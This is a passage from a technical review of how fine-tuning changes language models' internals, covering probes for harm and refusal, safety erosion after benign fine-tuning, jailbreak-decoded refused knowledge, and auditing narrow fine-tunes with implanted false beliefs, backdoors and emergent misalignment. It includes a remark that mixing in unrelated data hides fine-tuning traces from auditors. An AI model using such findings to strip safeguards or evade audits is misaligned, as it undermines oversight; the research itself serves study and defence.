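The BERT studies showed that information survives fine-tuning, but not whether the model could still use it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined this in models whose abilities they had chosen. Some of these models came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the researchers knew exactly what the model computed. Others were small GPT-style models trained on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random until only letters remain. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting a particular letter.

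In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count several letters, mostly *a*. Fine-tuning then trained it to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, Jain and colleagues planted a regularity: every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. This allowed a shortcut. If $C(x)$ is the number of *a*s in string $x$, the model can answer with

$$g(C(x))=C(x)+1$$

and never count a *b*. The old capability $C$ stays as it was, and fine-tuning only has to add the small function $g$, which Jain and colleagues call a *wrapper*. The shortcut fails on strings without the regularity. For a string with four *a*s and seven *b*s, it gives 5.

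The experiments varied the share of fine-tuning strings with the regularity (from none to all), how often the model had to count *b*s in pretraining (0.1%, 10% or 30% of the time), and the learning rate (a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate). When counting *b*s had been rare in pretraining, the tuned models did well only on strings with the regularity. When it had been common, they learned to count *b*s properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the regularity.

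In one of three tests for the old capability, Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer of the tuned model to predict the number of *a*s. In most conditions, the probe's accuracy rose through the layers much as it did in the original model, although the tuned model no longer gave that number as its answer. Accuracy dropped only when *b* had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning used the higher learning rate.

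The pruning test is stronger evidence because it measures the model's behaviour. In the models that had learned the shortcut, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of *a*s. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on *b*s. Deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the original one was almost certainly still there.

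Finally, they ran *reverse fine-tuning*, training the model on *a*s again after 10,000 steps of training on *b*s. The model relearned to count *a*s in 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if *b* had been rare. A control model that had counted *b*s from the start needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*s, and learned only at the higher learning rate. The advantage over the control was large when *b* had been common and modest when it had been rare.

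Jain and colleagues found a similar result with more natural text. They trained small models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a plot twist. At the lower learning rate, probes could still detect twists about as well as before fine-tuning. The table shows results during reverse fine-tuning for the method that suppressed twists most, at the higher learning rate, and for a control model pretrained without twists.

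| Steps of training to write twists | Stories with a twist, after suppression | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. So only the early gap deserves much weight.

The wrapper result also depends on the conditions, and is clearest with a low learning rate and a shortcut that the researchers planted. Still, it suggested that if an assistant's safety training is a thin wrapper over a model that keeps all its earlier abilities, further fine-tuning on harmless data might accidentally remove the wrapper.

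### Two probes, two labels

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used LoRA and 10,000 worked examples in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The examples contained no harmful material, but both models gave harmful answers to more of the 300 harmful test prompts after fine-tuning. The share rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

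To find out what had gone wrong, Zhu and colleagues trained two linear probes on the last prompt token at every layer, before and after fine-tuning. The probes used different prompts and labels.

| | Harm probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this request harmful? | Will this model refuse it? |
| Prompts | 300 harmful and 300 harmless | The same 300 harmful ones |
| Source of the labels | The dataset | The model's own answers, which another model judged |
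| 3B model before fine-tuning (36 layers) | 0.981 accuracy | Above its baseline from layer 18 |
| 3B model afterwards | 0.983 | At its baseline in every layer |
| 7B model before fine-tuning (28 layers) | 0.983 | Above its baseline in layers 15 to 19, among others |
| 7B model afterwards | 0.986 | At its baseline in every layer |

The baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 prompts, so predicting "refuse" every time is 91% accurate without using any activations. The baseline for the 7B model is 86%.

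The label a probe is trained to predict determines what such a study locates. A researcher who trained only the harm probe would see the same curve before and after fine-tuning, and would naturally conclude that fine-tuning had not affected the model's safety. With only the decision probe, the researcher would report damage from the middle layers upwards. Both probes read the same vectors, but only the decision labels differed between the two models, because they came from behaviour that fine-tuning had changed. The two decision probes therefore had different targets. Because every prompt in the decision set is harmful, detecting harm does not help predict which ones the model will refuse.

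Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tuned models can still perceive but fail at deciding. They have good evidence that perception survives, but their evidence about the decision is weaker than the word "collapse" suggests, partly because the decision probe barely beat its baseline even before fine-tuning. At layer 18 of the original 3B model, its accuracy was 0.923 against a baseline of 0.917, a difference of about two prompts in 300.

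Accuracy is also a poor measure when one answer is much more common. For example, a probe might give a 40% chance of being answered to every prompt the model will answer, and a 5% chance to every prompt it will refuse. It separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But none of its probabilities exceeds 50%, so it predicts "refuse" every time and its accuracy exactly matches the baseline. A decision probe with baseline accuracy may therefore still rank prompts usefully.

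The timing of the decision may matter too. The original models never wrote a chain of thought in the format of the training data, but the tuned 3B model did for 46% of the harmful prompts. Of the answers with a chain of thought, 41.7% were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without one. If the tuned model often decides whether to comply partway through its reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest reasoning models may do, a probe on the last prompt token is applied too early to detect the decision. Zhu and colleagues also found that two thirds of the harmful answers with a chain of thought mentioned safety or ethics in it, which is consistent with the model having information about harm that did not determine whether it complied.

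The paper's introduction describes the refusal rate as dropping from over 90% to chance level, but it was the probe's performance that dropped to chance. In the paper's results table, about three quarters or more of the harmful prompts still got no harmful answer.

The larger 14B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct did not give harmful answers more often after similar training, and its decision probe's peak rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.97 (the baseline was 0.93 both times). Of these three models, the probe dropped to its baseline only in the two that became less safe. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B also did not give harmful answers more often after reasoning training, so this side effect is not universal.

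Zhu and colleagues tested their choice of layers by training again with a penalty that discouraged the activations in those layers from moving along a direction that separates refusing from complying. They had chosen layers 20 to 26 in the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 in the 7B model by comparing activations, and the decision probe seemed to confirm the choice. It was about right for the 7B model, where the penalty cut harmful answers to 11.3%. In the 3B model the range was too narrow, and harmful answers fell only from 20.3% to 18.7% because activations in the later layers still moved. It took a penalty on layers 19 to 32 to bring the rate back to 10.0%.

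### The same label at two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness readable at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat markers. This suggests that researchers can also separate the two by keeping the harm label and changing the token they probe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 138 tuned models, made by fine-tuning eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets with several random seeds.

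Whether fine-tuning weakened refusal depended on the training data. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, weakened it in all 21 of the LoRA runs on the seven main models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so in only one model. For example, the original Llama 3.1 8B refuses when asked how to rob a bank. It still refuses after training on GSM8K, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca it begins to plan the robbery. Overall, 84 of the 138 tuned models had a rate of complying with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than that of the original model.

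Cao and colleagues applied frozen harm probes to the tuned models. For each probe they measured how far apart the harmful and harmless requests scored,

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

where each $\mu$ is a mean score and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and divided the tuned model's $d'$ by the original's. A ratio of 1 means that the old probe separates the classes as well as it ever did. The table gives the median ratios.

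| Probe | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Prompt's last token, refusal weakened | Prompt's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harm probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Retrained harm probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen harm probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

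Fine-tuning left the separation between harmful and harmless requests intact at the request's last token, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the prompt's last token, the separation shrank by more than half in models whose refusal had weakened, as harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca but barely changed, at 1.01, after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The models that lost the most refusal also lost the most separation (rank correlation −0.87). In the models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests they complied with had moved further (median 0.39) than those they still refused (median 0.62).

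The retrained probe recovered part of the loss, from 0.38 to 0.67. Fine-tuning had therefore partly rearranged the information, which lowers only a frozen probe's score, and partly reduced the separation itself. The length probe, used as a control, also scored lower at the prompt's last token. A drop there is expected for almost any property, because fine-tuning trains the model on answers and the first word of an answer comes from that token. But the length probe's score followed refusal much less closely than the harm probe's. For each of the eight original models, the harm probe's ratio was lower in every tuned version with weakened refusal than in every version that kept it. For the length probe, this held for only two of the eight.

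The change extended beyond the last few layers. At the prompt's last token, models with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model, and reached their lowest point in the last third. The change also appeared early in training. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the runs that ended with weakened refusal had already lost half of the separation, while harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

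These results are compatible with those from the harm probe in the Qwen models, even though that probe also read the last token of the prompt and stayed at 0.98. Zhu and colleagues retrained their probe and measured accuracy, which can stay high while two groups move closer together if they don't overlap much. Harmful requests also still ranked above harmless ones at that token in Cao and colleagues' tuned models, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Lee and colleagues had found a similar difference between ranking and threshold results after harmful fine-tuning.

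A probe trained on harm labels can learn to detect something other than harm. Cao and colleagues tested the original models' probes on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts at the prompt's last token, but only 1% to 6% at the request's last token. Chat models often refuse such prompts, so the probe at the end of the prompt seems to detect something closer to an inclination to refuse, although it was trained without refusal labels. The probe at the request's last token caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, though its ranking of requests carried over to those sources better than its threshold did.

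Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. The shrinking separation at the end of the prompt may weaken refusal, or it may only accompany the weakening.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

Refusal can also hide specific information. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests whether probes can read answers that a chat model declines to state. The questions concern countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, and one example is the average IQ of people in an occupation. Many of these questions have no sound answer, but the study does not require one because its labels are the numbers the model gave in response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around refusal.

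The activations came from a different, harmless prompt, which was "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, person or occupation. For each layer, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted a linear regression to predict the number the jailbroken model had given from the activation at the last token. For occupations, predictions from Gemma 2 9B's best layer typically had a correlation of around 0.7 with the model's answers on held-out examples, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. The correlations were lower in Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, often around 0.6.

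The probe may be reading a country's wealth or an occupation's prestige, from which the model would work out an IQ figure if prompted for one. A correlation of this size therefore does not show that the activation stores the figure itself. Picking the best layer on the evaluation data also inflates the correlation. The finding is still informative about fine-tuning, because a linear probe could predict the answer from activations on a prompt that neither asked for it nor triggered a refusal.

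Shrivastava and Holtzman then tested whether this information dates from pretraining. They trained probes on the base versions of the same three models, which answer such questions without a jailbreak, and applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions. For many questions, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. Transfer worked best for countries. It was often much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the probe trained on the chat model had also done badly. At least some of the refused information is therefore encoded along directions that formed in pretraining and changed little during chat training.

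### What pretraining had already supplied

In most of this work, fine-tuning leaves properties of the input readable and changes the activations closest to the response. However, a harm probe may be reading something so basic that hardly any fine-tuning would remove it. In that case, its steady score is little evidence of what fine-tuning did, including whether it changed the model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge intact.

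Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an exploratory write-up that Maruyama and Pace submitted to the forum LessWrong. They tracked harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. At each checkpoint, they built difference-of-means probes at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations.

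AUROC was already about 0.9 at the first checkpoint, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the probe was evidently detecting particular words. When Maruyama and Pace had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the AUROC of the earliest checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. In another test, the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced, so that both sets had the same sentence structure. The first checkpoint then scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.7, and later checkpoints mostly scored higher. On these harder tests, the model seems to learn to represent harmfulness in a way the probe can read, and it learns much of this before any fine-tuning.

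Probe directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked on checkpoints throughout pretraining but did much worse after fine-tuning. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards also worked on the fine-tuned models, and directions from the fine-tuned models worked on pretraining checkpoints back to about the same step. This suggests that a lasting direction formed partway through pretraining. But the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and even the direction from the untrained model scored well on later checkpoints. Successful transfer on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to meaning.

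The harmfulness directions rotated noticeably between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, and the directions for privacy violations and hate speech moved closer to the direction for general harm. Because the directions for all the categories rotated together, Maruyama and Pace think most of the change was a shift of the whole activation space and had little to do with harm itself. They chose layer 15 because it worked best in the final model, so they would have missed a direction that was clearer at another layer earlier in training.

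Word cues also explain part of Cao and colleagues' results, but not all of them. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and on requests from new sources the original models' probes dropped from near-perfect scores to AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96. However, matching harmful and harmless requests by word count changed almost nothing. More importantly, a request's words are the same whichever tuned model receives it, so word cues alone cannot explain why the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt shrinks most in the models that refuse least.

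Some of what a probe can find in a chat model comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, including Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a truthfulness direction from the difference between average activations on true and false statements, and what they call a refusal direction in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts. The truthfulness direction was very similar before and after fine-tuning, but the refusal direction was different. Probes retrained on each model could score well on both and miss that difference.

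## Measuring how far each layer moves during fine-tuning

A probe needs a label, so the researcher has to guess in advance which property fine-tuning might have affected. Comparing the two models' activations directly needs no such guess. The researcher runs the same text through both models and subtracts at every layer and token position:

$$\delta_\ell(x)=h_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x).$$

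This is the *activation difference* for the input $x$. There are several ways to reduce it to one number per layer, and which layer appears to have moved most can depend on the method.

### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the length (norm) of the difference, $\lVert\delta_\ell(x)\rVert$. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a difference of a given length is a smaller relative change at layer 30 than at layer 3. Dividing by the length of the original activation corrects for this.

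Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two activations:

$$\cos=\frac{h^{\text{orig}}\cdot h^{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert h^{\text{orig}}\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two activations point the same way, even if one is twice as long as the other. A value just below 1 can still correspond to a large difference. If two activations have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. Activations in the same layer also tend to share a large common component, which keeps the cosine high even when the other components change. For example, if the sign of an activation's second number indicates whether a request is harmful, a change from (10, 1) to (10, −1) reverses that indication, but the cosine between the two activations is 0.98.

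Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately on four tasks and compared its activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 with those of the original model. The cosine never fell below 0.96. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For the model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 for the dictionary coefficients. The autoencoder may account for part of that drop, because it learned its dictionary from the original model and sets coefficients below a threshold to zero, so a small movement across the threshold can look like a large change.

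Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a whole set of inputs is arranged. Let the rows of $X$ be the original model's activations for $n$ inputs at one layer, and let the rows of $Y$ be the tuned model's. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version, which *SliceFine* (2025) uses to compare layers before and after fine-tuning, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

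where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both models. Rotating the activation space or stretching it uniformly has no effect. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out, training that only rotated the space would leave CKA near 1 however far the cosine fell. CKA can therefore miss a change that is enough to break a frozen probe.

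The fourth measure applies to attention heads. At each token, a head spreads weights that add up to 1 over that token and the earlier ones. If $p$ is the original head's set of weights and $q$ the tuned head's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The measure is zero if a head's attention weights are identical before and after fine-tuning, and large if the tuned head gives very little weight to a token that had a lot before. It covers only which tokens a head reads from. Fine-tuning could change what the head copies from those tokens without changing any attention weights.

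### A large shift that carries no information

Suppose two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 10) to both. The activation difference is ten times as long as the original activations, and the cosine between the original and fine-tuned activations is only 0.10. But the difference is the same for both prompts, so it contains no information about which one the model received. The first coordinate still separates them as before. CKA stays at 1 because subtracting the means removes any shift that all inputs share, as *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) also notes.

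The table compares this case with three others.

| What fine-tuning does | Length of the difference | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same long vector to every activation | Large | Usually falls | 1 |
| Rotates the whole activation space by a large angle | Large | Falls | 1 |
| Doubles the length of every activation | Large | 1 | 1 |
| Erases one weak component, such as a record of harm | Small | Near 1 | Near 1 |

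The last row may matter most for safety, and all three measures would rank that layer as nearly unchanged.

Real activation differences usually have a constant part and a part that depends on the input. Writing $\delta(x)=\mu+\nu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average difference and $\nu(x)$ averages to zero, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nu(x)\rVert^2.$$

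A layer can have the largest average difference because of either $\mu$ or the input-dependent term. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) separates the two in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, after fine-tuning on narrow subjects. It gives both models blank, shuffled or random images, for which the input-dependent term should nearly average out, leaving an estimate of $\mu$. The researchers can then subtract this estimate while the model generates text, using a random vector of the same length as a control.

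### Where models change and which parts they use

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning would be enough to locate a behaviour if the layers that changed most were also the ones that produced it. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether they are in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on six datasets, updating all of its weights. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

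Li and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning had changed each layer's attention, averaging the KL divergence over tokens, test examples and heads. The pattern across layers varied with the model and the task. The average was about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B but only 0 to 1 in Llama 2 7B. They attribute this difference to larger models having more features they can reuse. But a value of 7 is extreme, because a head that had put all its weight on one token would now give that token less than 1%. Such a large change would be surprising after two or three passes through the data at an ordinary learning rate, so this comparison between models needs some caution.

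Next, they applied the logit lens at every layer and scored the answers with measures suited to each task. Early layers scored poorly both before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came in later layers. However, the logit lens favours late layers by construction. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to store information in the form the output layer uses, so fine-tuning could change an early layer considerably without improving its score.

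CKA does not use the output layer, so it avoids this problem. It also showed the most change near the end, with values between about 0.7 and 0.9 in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, this is only the last one or two. But a peak in the late layers may still come from changes to weights in earlier layers.

To find out which parts of a tuned model mattered for its task, Li and colleagues used *edge attribution patching*. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component's input, for example from an attention head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 8. The method estimates how much the model's answer would suffer if that connection carried the wrong information:

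1. Make a corrupted copy of each input that lacks the information needed for the task. In "a sometimes tedious film", a mask replaces "tedious". For question answering the mask covers the answer in the passage, and for translation it covers every English token.
2. Run the tuned model on both versions and record how each component's output differs between them.
3. On the intact version, calculate the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. Then compute the gradient, which gives the effect on this margin of a small change in each component's input.
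4. For each edge, multiply the difference in the information it carries by the gradient at its destination, and average over the examples.
5. Rank the edges by the size of the result and keep the top 400.

For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\Delta a_{u\to v}(x)\big]\Big|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin between the right and wrong answers, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $\Delta a_{u\to v}$ is the part of the change in that input that comes from $u$.

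The method is fast because it doesn't need a separate run for every edge. But it is an approximation, because it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. For instance, if an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change in its input hardly affects the weights. The gradient is then close to zero, even if replacing the input entirely would shift the head's attention to other tokens.

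Li and colleagues checked the ranking by patching edges directly, replacing what they carried with values from a corrupted run. Patching the top 400 edges reduced task performance by 79% to 86%, while patching 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. The ranking therefore identifies edges that matter more than average, but much of the rest of the network matters too. In another check, the models kept at least 90% of their performance with only the top 400 edges active. This is hard to reconcile with the random-edge result, because even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges, so a random 400 would include very few of the top ones. However, the two checks used different interventions. Setting an edge to zero only removes information, whereas a value from a corrupted run can push the model towards a wrong answer. The ranking also depended somewhat on how they corrupted the text. In GPT-2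 Small, replacing the mask with another word gave rankings with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 with the original.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention or activations had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient, so the evidence is mainly a visual comparison of layer profiles.

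If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing abilities, we should expect a mismatch between how much components change and how important attribution ranks them. In the counting models that Jain and colleagues studied, the shortcut added 1 to an old count of the letter *a*. Attribution would rank the old counting components as important although they had barely changed. Edge attribution on the tuned model alone measures which components the task depends on, including those the original model already supplied. To isolate what fine-tuning contributed, a researcher would also have to run edge attribution on the original model and compare the scores.

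The important components may still help predict side effects. When two dissimilar tasks shared more of them, fine-tuning on one tended to reduce performance on the other more. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B during training, performance on the second task improved by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they report. But freezing almost any large set of weights limits forgetting, so the result would be stronger with a comparison against freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components.

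Two studies of models that process images differ on whether the layers that change most also hold the task information. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), a version of Llama 3.2 Vision was fine-tuned to estimate the depth of floodwater from photographs. CKA was lowest, indicating the most change, in layers 13 to 22 of 40, but probes recovered the depth from layers 23 to 38. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a robot-control model and found that the final third of the layers changed most and also contained the computations tied to positions in space. However, it measured change using the cosine between average activations, which mainly detects a constant shift because averaging removes most of the variation between inputs.

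### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

A constant shift can reveal what the model was trained on, even though it carries no information about the current input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single narrow purpose. The original models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

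| Purpose of the training | Number of models |
|---|---|
| To believe a false fact, such as a wrong way to bake a cake | 20 |
| To give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also causes broader bad behaviour (*emergent misalignment*) | 6 |
| To give hints about a secret word without saying it | 6 |
| To love cats, using training data that consists only of number sequences | 1 |

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages using the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a prompt that repeats words in pairs, so that the model tends to respond with a word that matches the inserted vector. Steering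 adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text.

For the model that had learned a preference for cats from numbers, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the same model while it told a joke about a barista and a physicist made it write about a "cozy cat coffee". Across the kinds of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training.

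Minder and colleagues tested whether these clues would help an auditor by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out the purpose of the training. The agent could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| Information available to the agent | At least a rough idea of the purpose (grade 2 or more) | A detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
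|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 required only naming the approximate topic. An auditor who knows that a model was trained on medical topics still has to find out whether its advice is dangerous. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a later method that describes activation differences in sentences.

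Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced each activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on unrelated text, but replacing components along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

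Even within one model, the best layer for finding the trace depends on how one reads it. In tests on two small models, relevant tokens were most common at the last layer, whereas steering worked best from the middle layer.

### What a constant trace does to a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect bad financial advice, taking the positive examples from a model fine-tuned to give it and the negative examples from the original model. If fine-tuning added a vector $c$ to every activation, the average scores of the two groups would differ by $w\cdot c$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, even if the texts were identical. If this gap is five times the standard deviation within each group, AUROC is above 0.999. The probe can reach that AUROC at every layer where the shift is present without detecting anything about bad advice, and a plot of AUROC by layer would then show only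 which layers contain the shift.

Taking both groups from the tuned model removes the constant part of the trace, which shifts all the scores equally. However, the trace also varies with token position, and Minder and colleagues found it strongest near the start of a text. If the positive and negative examples come from different positions, a probe may still use the trace to separate them.

One simple check is to run the probe on unrelated text. If the probe labels a weather report from the tuned model as bad financial advice, it is probably detecting the trace. A second check is to fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues built such controls for models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Two apparent successes of their methods also appeared in the controls,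 so those differences came from training on the prompts, not from a backdoor.

These problems limit what we can learn about ordinary training from narrow test models. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the training when they compared three base models with their chat versions. The real training data was unavailable, however, so they had to judge relevance using a public chat dataset. Three vision-language models trained on broader subjects (food, biomedical images and satellite images) had only weak traces. A layer that stands out in a model trained only on false baking tips may therefore not stand out in a model trained on thousands of different tasks.

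Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied changes in safety that may be unintended side effects of fine-tuning. They measured how safety had changed in each of 213 fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which were often trained for purposes unrelated to safety. A locating method that works on deliberately implanted behaviours still needs testing on models like these.

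### Mixing in other data

Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data makes the trace much weaker. Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the auditing agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic.

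When unrelated data is mixed in, the model may not learn the intended behaviour as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace almost disappeared with the 4,000 samples, but the model also became less likely to accept the false facts. This drop was smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the false beliefs. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

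The results were more encouraging for emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice training data weakened the trace, but the broader bad behaviour largely persisted, so it doesn't depend on the trace keeping its original strength.

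## Removing or adding the direction a probe finds

Probes and activation differences can show that a model's activations encode a property, but the property may not affect the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the property's direction and check whether the output changes.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that computes a sum it never uses. The network takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and its three hidden units hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$. The output copies the middle unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read $x+y$ perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9. Setting the middle unit to zero changes the output to 0, but a probe on that unit alone cannot recover $x+y$, because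 the inputs 1, 1 and 7 also add up to 9 even though their $x+y$ is 2. Anyone who used probes to look for $x+y$ would therefore pick a unit that has no effect on the output.

### Properties a model keeps without needing them

Trained networks also hold information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained four kinds of sentence encoder to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on these encoders were 78.4% to 82.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on encoders trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses were 80.4% to 82.9% accurate. Results were similar when the probes tested whether a subject or object was singular or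 plural.

Most of the tense information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to 61–64%, and it was still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. A fine-tuned language model keeps far more of its base model than word vectors, as the harm probes on base models showed.

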